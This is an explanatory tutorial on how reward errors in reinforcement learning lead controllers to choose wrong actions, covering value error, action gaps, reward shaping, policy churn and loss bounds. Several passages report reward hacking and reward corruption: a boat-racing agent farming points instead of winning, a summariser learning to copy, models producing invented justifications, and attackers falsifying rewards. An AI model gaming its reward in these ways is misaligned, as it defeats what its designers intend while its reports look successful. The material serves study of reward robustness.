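# How errors in the reward signal lead learned controllers to choose wrong actions

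## What are a reward channel, value error and decision error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it moves towards the actions that produce the highest total reward. When its actions operate a physical system, engineers call the program a controller. They have applied the method to chemical reactors, the heating of buildings, robots and cars. The reward is the controller's only information about what its designers want, so an error in the reward can teach it to act wrongly, although often the controller still learns the right action.

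### States, actions and returns

*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) introduces the parts of reinforcement learning with a small chemical process. The *state* is the temperature and concentration in the vessel. An *action* sets the flow of coolant or the feed of reactant. The next state depends on the action and partly on chance. For example, from a medium temperature, a high coolant flow lowers the temperature with probability 90%, and in the other 10% of cases a disturbance leaves it unchanged. Each step also produces a cost, which grows with the distance from a target state or with the energy used. Control engineers usually minimise costs, while computer scientists maximise rewards. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so results in one form also apply to the other.

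A *policy* is the rule by which the controller picks an action in each state. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards that each of them earns over time, and this total is the *return*:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ makes later rewards count for less. If a process runs without end, γ has to be below 1, or the sum of rewards could grow without limit. A value near 1 means a long horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value. Practical controllers use such values. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), for example, uses 0.99 for a learned controller of heating and cooling.

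A made-up tank is simple enough to work out by hand. Its controller has two actions, "vent" and "hold". Venting earns a reward of 1 per step and holding earns 0.5. The discount factor is 0.99. The tank has only one state, which never changes, so the controller faces the same choice at every step. (In a real tank, holding would raise the pressure. Leaving this out means that nothing except the reward can mislead the controller.)

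The best policy is to vent every time, and its return is

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

The *action value* of an action, written Q, is the expected return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. For the tank the two action values are

$$Q(\text{vent}) = 1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100, \qquad Q(\text{hold}) = 0.5 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99.5.$$

The value of holding is high because it is the return from holding once and then venting at every later step. A controller that always holds earns only 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The *action gap* is the difference between the best and second-best action values in a state, here 0.5. It is small compared with the values, as is often the case when the horizon is long and one step contributes little to the total.

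A *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest estimated action value in every state. If those estimates are correct, a greedy controller vents.

### How Q-learning estimates the values

A controller rarely starts with the correct values, since it knows neither the rewards nor the effects of its actions. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience. The controller keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, it changes one entry:

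$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

The controller adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of whichever action looks best in the new state. This sum is the target, *y*. The controller then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target, where α is the learning rate.

Suppose the table for the tank starts at zero and α is 0.1. The first vent has a target of 1, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.1. If the controller then holds, the target is 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.599, and the estimate for holding rises to about 0.06. Over many steps, the entries climb towards 100 for venting and 99.5 for holding. Errors spread through the table because part of each target is an estimate. If the entry for venting is the larger one and is 1 too high, the target for every holding update is 0.99 too high.

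Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct action values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and a learning rate that shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly. The controller must also keep trying every action in every state, which a purely greedy controller would not do. The heating controller in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* therefore explores all the time at first, then lowers its exploration rate from 1.0 to 0.01. Because its rewards are always negative, starting the table at zero also makes untried actions look better than tried ones.

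### True reward and observed reward

The *r* in the update is the *observed reward*, the number that reaches the controller through the *reward channel*. This channel consists of the sensors, code, data links and, in some systems, human raters that turn events in the plant into that number. The *true reward* is the number that would express what the designers want, but Q-learning receives only the observed reward.

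*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models the problem formally and gives the example of a house robot that steps into the shower. The water short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward stays at its maximum from then on, even though the house is still dirty.

Four things can make the two rewards differ. The mildest is *unbiased noise*, where the reading scatters around the right value. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, point to robot sensors, whose output shifts with temperature and lighting. Whether such scatter is unbiased depends on the sensor, and Wang, Liu and Li expect observed rewards to be biased in practice.

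*Faults* in sensors or software can also cause reward errors. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a real case. The researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term that governed how far the model could drift from natural language. As a result, the model wrote fluent text while aiming for the worst ratings. The raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

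*Falsification* is done deliberately by an attacker. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) describes a drone whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from a destination. An attacker who fakes the GPS signal also fakes the reward. Huang and Zhu distinguish falsification from unintended faults because an attacker has a goal, such as making the drone learn a particular policy, and can introduce errors where they help achieve it.

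In all these cases the channel distorts a correctly defined reward. In *misspecification*, the channel works but the definition is wrong. Everitt and colleagues retell the case of a program playing a boat-racing game that found a small lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting the same targets, collecting a high score while losing every race. The score was accurate, but the designers had wanted the boat to win. Everitt and colleagues call both this and the shower case reward corruption, which suits their mathematics. The distinction matters to an engineer because the repairs differ. A new sensor would fix the robot's reward but not the boat's. Engineers may also be slow to suspect the definition. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that they typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute and deploy the best policy for it.

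When human raters supply the reward, it can be hard to tell a misspecified reward from an error in the reward channel. In a second experiment, OpenAI paid people to compare summaries and told them to penalise inaccuracy, but did not tell them to penalise copying. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles did not appear in the source, compared with 96.7% in the reference summaries. This is a misspecified reward if one blames the instructions, but a channel error if one blames the raters, who had found that copied text was quick to approve.

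### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the tank's meter is noisy and reports a reward of either 1.8 or 0.2, with equal chance, for each vent. A few low readings in a row could make holding look better for a while. But the mean is still 1, and the average of 400 readings is typically within about 0.04 of it. Q-learning with a shrinking learning rate averages rewards in much the same way, so the controller ends up venting.

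Now suppose the meter is steady but reads 0.6 too high whenever the controller holds. Every reading for holding is then 1.1, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The table converges to 110 for holding and 1 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.9 for venting, so more data makes the controller choose holding more reliably. It then holds at every step and gets a true return of 50, half of what it could have earned.

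Watkins and Dayan's proof that Q-learning converges allows random rewards as long as their mean depends only on the state and action, and a key step relies on the recorded data being unbiased. If the rewards have a consistent bias, Q-learning still converges, but to the values that are correct for the biased reward. Huang and Zhu prove this for any bounded falsification of the reward that is fixed for each state-action pair.

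Random errors can still bias the reward. Suppose true rewards are 0 or 1, and the channel turns a 1 into a 0 with probability 0.3 and a 0 into a 1 with probability 0.1. The mean observed reward is then 0.7 for a true 1 and 0.1 for a true 0. Both means are wrong, but the better outcome still has the higher one because the flip rates are the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues show that if the rates are known, the rewards can be corrected so that their mean is right and Q-learning converges to the correct values, though it needs more samples. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) includes a similar calculation for language models that learn from automatically tested answers. If a single random draw decides whether to flip all the scores in a group of answers, the expected direction of learning stays the same as long as the probability of a flip is below one half. The paper cautions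 that this result depends on that corruption rule and does not hold for faulty checkers in general.

Real-world noise, however, is often systematic, according to *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which also studies language models. One cause, described in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), is that AI models used to supply labels can err consistently in one direction. A badly calibrated pressure gauge would cause the same kind of error in a plant.

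Rare errors can also shift the mean a long way. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) includes experiments with a simulated taxi that earns about +20 for a correct drop-off and loses about 1 for each step on the way. An adversary occasionally replaces the +20 with an extreme negative number, and ordinary Q-learning can be highly sensitive to this. If one in twenty correct drop-offs were recorded as −1,000, for example, the mean observed reward for a correct drop-off would be 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31, even though 95% of the readings were right.

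### From wrong values to wrong actions

*Value error* is the difference between an estimated action value and the correct one. *Decision error* is choosing an action other than the best one under the true reward. In the tank with the biased meter, the value errors are 9.9 for venting and 10.5 for holding, and the controller makes a decision error by holding.

Value error and decision error match two tasks that Rawat distinguishes in reinforcement learning. Prediction means estimating the return of a fixed policy, and control means finding the policy with the highest return. A controller can be good at control even if it is poor at prediction.

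*Regret* is the true return that a policy loses through decision errors, compared with the best policy. Always holding has a regret of 100 − 50 = 50. Regret has to be calculated from true rewards because the misled controller's observed rewards total 110, which would make it appear better than the best policy.

A large regret is one thing that people mean when they call a controller unsafe. The other is that it enters a state that it should never enter, such as a temperature above a critical limit. Bloor and colleagues write this second requirement as a limit on probability:

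$$P(x_t \in X_t) \ge 1 - \delta_t$$

At each time *t*, the state $x_t$ must lie in the allowed set $X_t$ except with some small probability $\delta_t$. Meeting this constraint is separate from earning a high average reward. A reactor controller that keeps the vessel far too cold never overheats it but loses most of the yield. Another controller may earn close to the maximum reward on average and still overheat the vessel once a year. Bloor and colleagues note that the standard framework for constraints in reinforcement learning usually enforces them only in expectation, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. Safe reinforcement learning, a separate field, also tries to keep the controller out of forbidden states during learning.

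Reward errors are not always harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves this for policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of outputs directly. It classifies reward errors by their effect on how much the true reward rises during training, and finds that some are harmful, some benign and some beneficial.

The tank example shows that the size of a value error doesn't determine how much return the controller loses. Suppose the meter adds 1 to every reward, whichever action the controller takes. The estimated values become 200 for venting and 199.5 for holding. Both are wrong by 100, but the controller still vents and loses nothing. Now suppose the estimates are 99.7 for venting and 99.8 for holding. Each is wrong by only 0.3, just over half the action gap, but a greedy controller that keeps these estimates always holds and loses half its return.

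## How can a small value error change the chosen action?

A small change in the rewards can change a controller's action values by only a limited amount. But a greedy controller picks the action with the highest value, so when two values are close, even a small change can reverse its choice. This is why a value error of 0.3 could make the tank controller choose the wrong action in one case, while an error of 100 didn't change its choice in another.

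### How far a reward error can move the values

If the observed reward is within *d* of the true reward for every state and action, then every action value is within *d*/(1 − γ) of its true value.

The proof compares two tables. Let *Q* hold the correct action values and *Q̃* the values that Q-learning converges to when it receives the wrong rewards *r̃*. Let *E* be the largest difference between matching entries. Each entry is a reward plus γ times the expected best value in the next state, so

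$$|\tilde Q(s,a)-Q(s,a)| \;\le\; |\tilde r(s,a)-r(s,a)| + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Bigl|\max_b \tilde Q(s',b)-\max_b Q(s',b)\Bigr|.$$

The reward term is at most *d*. The other term is at most γ*E*, because if no entry in a state differs by more than *E*, the highest entries cannot differ by more than *E* either. Every difference in the table is therefore at most *d* + γ*E*. Since *E* is itself one of these differences,

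$$E \le d + \gamma E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}.$$

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a version of this proof that also covers continuous states and actions. Huang and Zhu prove the same bound for falsified costs.

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 100*d*. The value error in the tank example equals this bound when the meter adds 1 to every reward, because both values then rise by 100. The true error is often much smaller. When the meter read 0.6 too high only for holding, the bound was 60, but the values were wrong by 9.9 and 10.5. In that case, switching from venting to holding raised the controller's observed reward by only 0.1 per step, and this gain accumulated over the horizon.

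The bound depends on the largest reward error, so a single reading that is far off can make it useless even if all the others are accurate.

### Why the action jumps

One can plot the tank's two action values as a point, with the value of venting on the horizontal axis and the value of holding on the vertical axis. The greedy controller vents when the point is below the diagonal and holds when it is above. Because these two regions touch along the diagonal, the points (100, 99.999) and (100, 100.001) lead to opposite actions even though they are only 0.002 apart.

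With more states and actions the picture has more dimensions, but each policy still has its own region, made up of all the tables for which that policy is greedy. Any two of these regions touch, even if their policies disagree in every state. Suppose every entry in a table is 100. Adding 0.001 to the entries for the actions a policy chooses makes that policy the greedy one, and this works for any policy. No fixed margin of accuracy can therefore protect every controller. A particular controller usually has some margin, because its correct values usually lie some way inside a region. In the tank example, where the values are 100 and 99.5, venting remains the greedy action unless at least one value moves by 0.25 or more.

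It might seem that real reward errors would rarely produce exactly the change in values that flips a choice. But Xu shows that every change in the table corresponds to some change in the rewards, which one can find by running the definition of the action value backwards:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\max_b Q(s',b).$$

Suppose venting and holding both earn 1 per step, so that their values tie at 100. According to the formula, the value of holding rises to 100.01 and the value of venting stays at 100 if holding earns 1.0001 and venting earns 0.9901. Each reward has changed by less than 0.01, but a controller that had settled on venting now holds at every step. The same construction works for any increase in the value of holding, however small.

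If two actions are equally good, a small error that switches the controller from one to the other does no harm. The switch matters when the actions tie only because the reward leaves something out. Xu applies the argument to language models that earn a reward for a correct final answer and nothing for the reasoning. Sound reasoning and an invented justification that reach the correct answer then have the same value, and a small extra term in the reward, such as a penalty for length, can determine which one the model produces. Designers can also deliberately add a small bonus to break the tie in favour of the behaviour they want.

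A tiny reward change can break a tie between the best actions, but it cannot make a clearly worse action the best. Xu proves that the policy varies continuously with the reward if the best action is unique and stays unique for all rewards close to the current ones. When the controller chooses from a finite list of actions, this means that a small enough reward error does not change the action.

Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. The probability of venting would be 50% at an exact tie and 100% as soon as venting was ahead by any amount. Xu shows that *entropy regularisation* does remove it. This method adds a bonus for randomness to the objective, so that the probability of an action rises gradually with its lead. In the tank, where venting leads by 0.5, the controller would vent with probability

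$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5/\tau}},$$

where τ is the weight on randomness. This is 99.3% for τ = 0.1 and 73% for τ = 0.5. A larger τ makes the policy less sensitive to reward errors, but the controller then holds more often even when its values are correct.

### The action gap and the half-gap rule

How much value error can a greedy controller tolerate in a given state? The answer depends on the action gap. Let *a* be the best action in the state, *b* any other action and *g* the gap. Suppose that every estimate $\hat Q$ is within *e* of the correct value. Then the estimate for the best action is at least *Q*(*a*) − *e*. The estimate for the other action is at most *Q*(*b*) + *e*, and *Q*(*b*) is at most *Q*(*a*) − *g*. Subtracting one from the other gives

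$$\hat Q(a)-\hat Q(b) \;\ge\; g - 2e.$$

If *e* is less than half the gap, the right-hand side is positive and the controller still chooses *a*. This is the half-gap rule. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) uses this argument to explain why controllers often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still poor. Once the error is below half the gap, more accurate estimates don't change the choice in that state.

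The gap between the tank's two action values is 0.5, so the controller chooses correctly whenever both errors are below 0.25. The earlier errors of 0.3 caused a wrong choice only because one estimate was too low and the other too high. If both had been 0.3 too low, the estimates would have been 99.7 and 99.2, and the controller would have vented. The half-gap rule covers the worst case, in which the errors have opposite signs. If overestimates count as positive errors and underestimates as negative, the controller chooses wrongly exactly when the worse action's error exceeds the better action's error by more than the gap.

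Combining the rule with the smoothness bound gives a guarantee in terms of rewards. The choice in a state cannot change if every reward error is below

$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

For the tank this is 0.0025 per step, which is pessimistic by a factor of 100, since the tank tolerates steady reward errors of up to 0.25 on each action. Both actions lead back to the same state, so errors after the current step affect both values equally and cancel in the comparison.

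The errors don't cancel if the actions lead to different places. Suppose a controller must choose once between two valves. Valve A starts a process that earns 1 per step for ever, and valve B starts one that earns 0.995 per step for ever. The step on which it chooses earns nothing. The action values are 99 and 98.505, a gap of 0.495, which is almost the same as in the tank. If the meter reads 0.0026 too low in the first process and 0.0026 too high in the second, the learned values become 98.743 and 98.762, and the controller picks the wrong valve. A meter error of about a quarter of one per cent is enough because it repeats at every later step and the two processes never meet again.

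Two actions can have nearly equal values even when the rewards and harms involved are large. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to eat cake. Eating earns a reward of 1, but half the time it leads to a bad state that the program can never leave. The expected harm slightly outweighs the reward, so eating once and abstaining afterwards has a value of −ε, where ε is a small positive number. Always abstaining has a value of 0 and is therefore best. The gap between the two values is only ε, so a value error of about that size can make the program eat cake every time.

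Gaps also differ from state to state. Farahmand computed them for a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states with a discount factor of 0.95, and found that very few states had a gap close to zero. The controller improved its estimates by repeatedly recalculating the table. Each time the largest value error halved, the return lost through wrong actions fell to roughly 28% of its previous level. As the errors shrank, they fell below half the gap in more states.

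### Large errors that change nothing

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number scales every gap between them by that number, so it is as harmless as adding 1 to both of the tank's rewards. A much wider class of harmless changes comes from *reward shaping*, which gives a learner extra rewards for progress so that it does not have to wait for success at the end.

Arbitrary extra rewards can lead a controller to choose the wrong action. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging dock, and its designers add a bonus of 1 for every step from a square far from the dock to a nearer one. The robot can walk back and forth between the two squares and collect the bonus every second step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, these bonuses are worth about 50 in total, which may be more than the reward for docking.

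Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids such errors, and traced several known failures of shaping to bonuses that did not have it. The designers assign each state a number Φ, called its potential, and add the following reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the far square has potential 0 and the near one has potential 1, a step towards the dock earns a reward of 0.99 and a step back earns −1. The step back comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.99, and the two rewards add up to 0.

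The same cancellation happens along any path. The extra rewards add up to

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr) + \gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends on the starting state but not on the actions. Every action value in a state therefore shifts by the same amount, −Φ(*s*), and the gap stays the same. Adding 1 to every reward in the tank is a special case in which every state has a potential of −100. The extra reward is then 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, and every value rises by 100.

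Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best action unchanged only if the process never ends. If a robot gets 10 for docking, which ends the task, and nothing for any other step, it should dock at once. If the designers add 1 to every reward, docking at once gives 11, but wandering for ever gives a discounted total of 100. A potential-based bonus avoids this problem as long as the designers give the finished state a potential of zero.

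Ng and colleagues also proved that any change that isn't potential-based, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, will mislead the learner in at least some tasks. Knowing more about the task makes it possible to choose other changes that are safe there. In the tank, for example, one could cut the reward for holding from 0.5 to zero, which is not a potential-based change, and venting would still be best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies.

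*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with the potentials added to its Q-value table. Starting values affect how quickly Q-learning finds the right policy but not which policy it converges to, so potential-based rewards don't change the final policy either.

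### Why fast control loops need more accurate values

Many controllers make decisions several times a second or faster. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) lists robotic manipulation, driving and the regulation of water reservoirs among the systems where this can happen. Deciding more often should help by letting the controller react sooner, but it also shrinks the action gap.

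Suppose the tank earns 1 per second while it vents and 0.5 per second while it holds, and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. If the controller decides every *h* seconds, each step has a reward of *h* times the rate and a discount factor of 0.99 to the power *h*. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) use the same scaling in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, and point out that a faster controller would become short-sighted if the discount factor per step stayed fixed. At 100 decisions per second, a factor of 0.99 per step would give a horizon of about one second instead of 100.

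The action values are now

$$Q(\text{vent}) = \frac{h}{1-0.99^h}, \qquad Q(\text{hold}) = 0.5h + 0.99^h\,Q(\text{vent}),$$

and the gap between them is 0.5*h*. Holding for a hundredth of a second and venting ever after is almost as good as venting throughout.

| Time between decisions | Value of venting | Action gap | Value error tolerated | Steady reward bias tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 per second |
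| 0.1 second | 99.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.25 per second |
| 0.01 second | 99.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.25 per second |

At 100 decisions per second, the estimates have to be accurate to about 25 parts in a million. The last column, by contrast, is constant. If the meter reads *b* per second too low for venting and *b* per second too high for holding, the observed gap is 0.5*h* − 2*bh*. This is positive whenever *b* is below 0.25, whatever *h* is, because the true gap and the bias in one step's reward both shrink in proportion to *h*. A faster loop therefore leaves the tank no more vulnerable to a steadily biased meter, but it does make the tank more vulnerable to errors in the value estimates, such as those from a neural network that fits its data imperfectly, because nothing makes these errors shrink with *h*.

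Tallec and colleagues prove that this happens in any system that changes smoothly. An action that lasts a short time *h* earns a reward proportional to *h* and moves the state by a distance proportional to *h*, so the best return available from the new state is almost the same as from the old one. Each action's value therefore equals the value of the state plus a term proportional to *h*, and only that term differs between actions. In the limit of continuous time, all actions in a state have the same value, so the action values contain no information about which action is best.

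Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, had already described the problem and proposed a remedy. Instead of one table of action values, the controller learns the value of each state, *V*(*s*), and separately the *advantage* of each action:

$$A(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{h}.$$

Dividing by *h* keeps the advantages on the same scale however often the controller decides. In the tank, venting has an advantage of 0 and holding has an advantage of −0.5, so each value can be wrong by up to 0.25 without changing the choice.

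Baird tested Q-learning and advantage updating on one very simple control problem. The state is a single number *x*, the action *u* sets how fast it changes, and the cost per unit of time is *x*² + *u*². With a time step of 1, Q-learning needed 382 learning steps to find the right policy to three decimal places. It needed 9,032 with a time step of 0.001, and 1,032,482 with a time step of 0.00001. Advantage updating needed 196, 216 and 216 learning steps for the same three time steps. Baird tuned Q-learning's learning rate more finely, which if anything favoured Q-learning. Noise in the reward also hurt Q-learning more. At the highest noise level, with a time step of 0.1, Q-learning needed 13,183 learning steps and advantage updating needed 1,902. Baird said more research was needed to tell whether the result held for other problems.

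Later experiments supported the same conclusion. Harmon, Baird and Klopf found in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* that Q-learning failed to converge in a simulated pursuit game as the time step became small, while advantage updating converged at every step size. Tallec and colleagues then applied the idea to neural networks. In their tests, two widely used methods based on action values, deep Q-learning and DDPG (its relative for continuous actions), collapsed at small time steps. Their version of advantage updating performed similarly over a wide range of step sizes. They add that the same difficulty should arise wherever the return depends on many small individual actions, not just when time steps are small.

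Researchers are still working on this problem. In 2023 Jia and Zhou introduced a continuous-time counterpart of the advantage, the "little q-function", for systems that also move at random. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) describes another obstacle in these systems, where the usual training error can mostly reflect random motion instead of mistakes in the values. Over a time *h*, random motion typically shifts the state by an amount proportional to the square root of *h*, but the effect of an action is proportional to *h*. At *h* = 0.0001, the square root of *h* is 0.01, which is 100 times larger than *h*.

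Baird's remedy also makes the learner more complicated, since it has to learn two connected quantities at once. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) criticizes deep advantage updating and the later q-function methods for the same reason, and seeks a single function of state and action that keeps the ranking of actions at small time steps. Shorter time steps can also weaken theoretical guarantees, because they mean more steps in the same period, and standard bounds on regret get worse with the number of steps. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, prove a bound that does not get worse, but it requires conditions on the stability of the system and the smoothness of its values.

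### How often the chosen action changes during training

Small gaps between action values matter in deep Q-learning because the value estimates keep changing. This method stores the values in a neural network instead of a table, so each update to fit a small batch of examples also changes the values of states outside the batch.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value. They trained two programs, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games and compared each network with a copy from one update earlier. The greedy action had changed in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. A program of this kind makes around ten million updates in training, so at a rate of 10% the greedy action in the average state changes about a million times. Schaul and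 colleagues call these changes *policy churn*.

About one update is enough to change the greedy action in 10% of states. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the inventors of deep Q-learning, how many updates this would take, the median answer was 1,000.

Small action gaps partly explain churn. When the researchers used a learning rule that widens these gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions, churn fell substantially. They also ruled out several other causes. Churn stayed high when they trained on a fixed set of data, and when they replaced the usual targets, which are partly estimates, with returns the program had actually obtained. In these tests, it dropped sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They concluded that churn probably requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect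 every state.

The chosen action can change without the decision getting worse. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update late in training, when the program was arguably playing perfectly. In many states several actions lead to the same result, for example when a character is falling and cannot steer. This churn even helped the programs learn, because it made them try different actions. In many games they did well without any deliberate exploration, but when the researchers also removed the churn from the program's behaviour, performance often collapsed.

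Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, take a less favourable view of churn. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, they found that as unintended changes in value accumulated over successive updates, the greedy action changed in more and more states. The changed values and actions then enter the next training targets, so the errors can compound. They also found churn in PPO, TD3 and SAC, which learn a policy directly instead of deriving it from the values. Most scores improved when they added a penalty for changing the network's output on states outside the batch. With a network four times wider than usual, the penalty raised PPO's average score in controlling a simulated four-legged robot from 3,014 to 4,917.

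The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schaul and colleagues found that a program kept most of churn's benefit for exploration when it acted on a copy of its network that was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates. Deep Q-learning therefore produces far more churn than exploration needs, and a designer can remove much of it. These measurements all come from games and simulated robots, so the rate of churn in a working plant could be quite different.

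Churn stops when training stops. If engineers freeze the network before they install the controller, the controller will always take the same action in the same state. In a state where the gap between action values is small, though, that action may depend on which update they stopped at. A controller that keeps learning while it runs the plant can switch between venting and holding from one update to the next, even if nothing in the tank or its meter has changed.

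## How much return does a wrong action lose?

If the tank controller holds once and vents at every later step, it loses 0.5, which is the action gap. If it holds at every step, it loses 50. The return lost to a value error therefore depends on how much one wrong choice can lose and how often the controller repeats it.

### What inaccurate values can cost

Let *a* be the best action in a state and *b* the action that the greedy controller picks. If every estimate is within *e* of the correct value, the half-gap rule limits how much worse *b* can be:

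$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\;\le\;2e.$$

This is the most that one wrong choice can lose if the controller acts optimally afterwards. But the controller goes on using the same estimates, so it may choose wrongly again in the next state. Let *L*(*s*) be the regret of the greedy policy from state *s*, and let *L* be the largest regret in any state. The regret consists of what the current choice loses plus the discounted regret from the next state:

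$$L(s)=\bigl[Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\bigr]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,L(s')\;\le\;2e+\gamma L.$$

This also holds in the state where the regret is largest, so *L* ≤ 2*e* + γ*L*, and therefore

$$L\;\le\;\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The loss in the tank example comes very close to this bound. If the estimates are 99.749 for venting and 99.751 for holding, each is wrong by 0.251, or about a quarter of one per cent. The controller then holds at every step and loses 50, which is half the return, while the bound is 2 × 0.251 / 0.01 = 50.2.

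Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived this limit for Q-learning. Their main theorem concerns controllers that store one value for each state. Such a controller knows the rewards and the effects of its actions, and picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. The estimates enter this sum only through the next state, so γ multiplies their errors, and the loss is at most

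$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Singh and Yee credit the result to a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas, where it appears without the factor γ. They wanted to know whether small approximation errors could make a controller arbitrarily bad, and the theorem rules this out. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can be up to 198 times the error, a limit Rawat calls "pessimistic but finite".

In some tasks, the loss reaches the bound. The following example is adapted from *Action-gap in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2022); with the original rewards, the loss is about half the bound. From state 1, the controller can stay, which earns nothing, or move to state 2. The move and every later step in state 2 each earn 1.98. With γ = 0.99, both states have a correct value of 198. Suppose the estimates are wrong by 1 in opposite directions, 199 for state 1 and 197 for state 2. Staying then appears to be worth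 0.99 × 199 = 197.01, and moving appears to be worth 1.98 + 0.99 × 197 = 197.01. A controller that always breaks this tie by staying never leaves state 1 and loses the full return of 198.

In both examples, one estimate is too high and another too low. If all the errors have the same sign, as when a controller overestimates everything, a wrong choice loses at most *e* instead of 2*e*. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) proves this for tasks that end when the controller reaches a goal, and the same argument works with discounting.

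An engineer cannot measure *e* directly, because that would require the correct values. For controllers that store state values, Singh and Yee describe a substitute. The engineer recalculates every estimate once from the rewards and the estimated values of the next states, and notes the largest change, δ. Every estimate is then within δ/(1 − γ) of the correct value. If the estimate for the tank's state is 99, for example, recalculating gives 1 + 0.99 × 99 = 99.01. The change is 0.01, which gives a bound of 1, and the actual error is also 1. But the calculation uses the observed rewards. If those come from a biased meter and the estimates fit them exactly, recalculating changes nothing, so δ is zero however large the bias is.

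### What a wrong reward can cost

Suppose the controller finds the optimal policy for an observed reward that is wrong by up to *d*. Its action values can then be wrong by up to *d*/(1 − γ). Substituting this for *e* in the bound above gives a limit of 2*d*/(1 − γ)² on the lost return. This limit is much too high, and comparing whole policies gives a tighter one.

Under a fixed policy, the observed reward differs from the true reward by at most *d* at each step. The policy's observed return $\tilde G$ therefore differs from its true return *G* by at most *d*/(1 − γ). Let π be the best policy for the true reward and $\tilde\pi$ the best policy for the observed reward. Then

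$$G(\pi)\;\le\;\tilde G(\pi)+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;\tilde G(\tilde\pi)+\frac{d}{1-\gamma}\;\le\;G(\tilde\pi)+\frac{2d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The middle step holds because no policy has a higher observed return than $\tilde\pi$. The controller follows $\tilde\pi$, so it loses at most 2*d*/(1 − γ).

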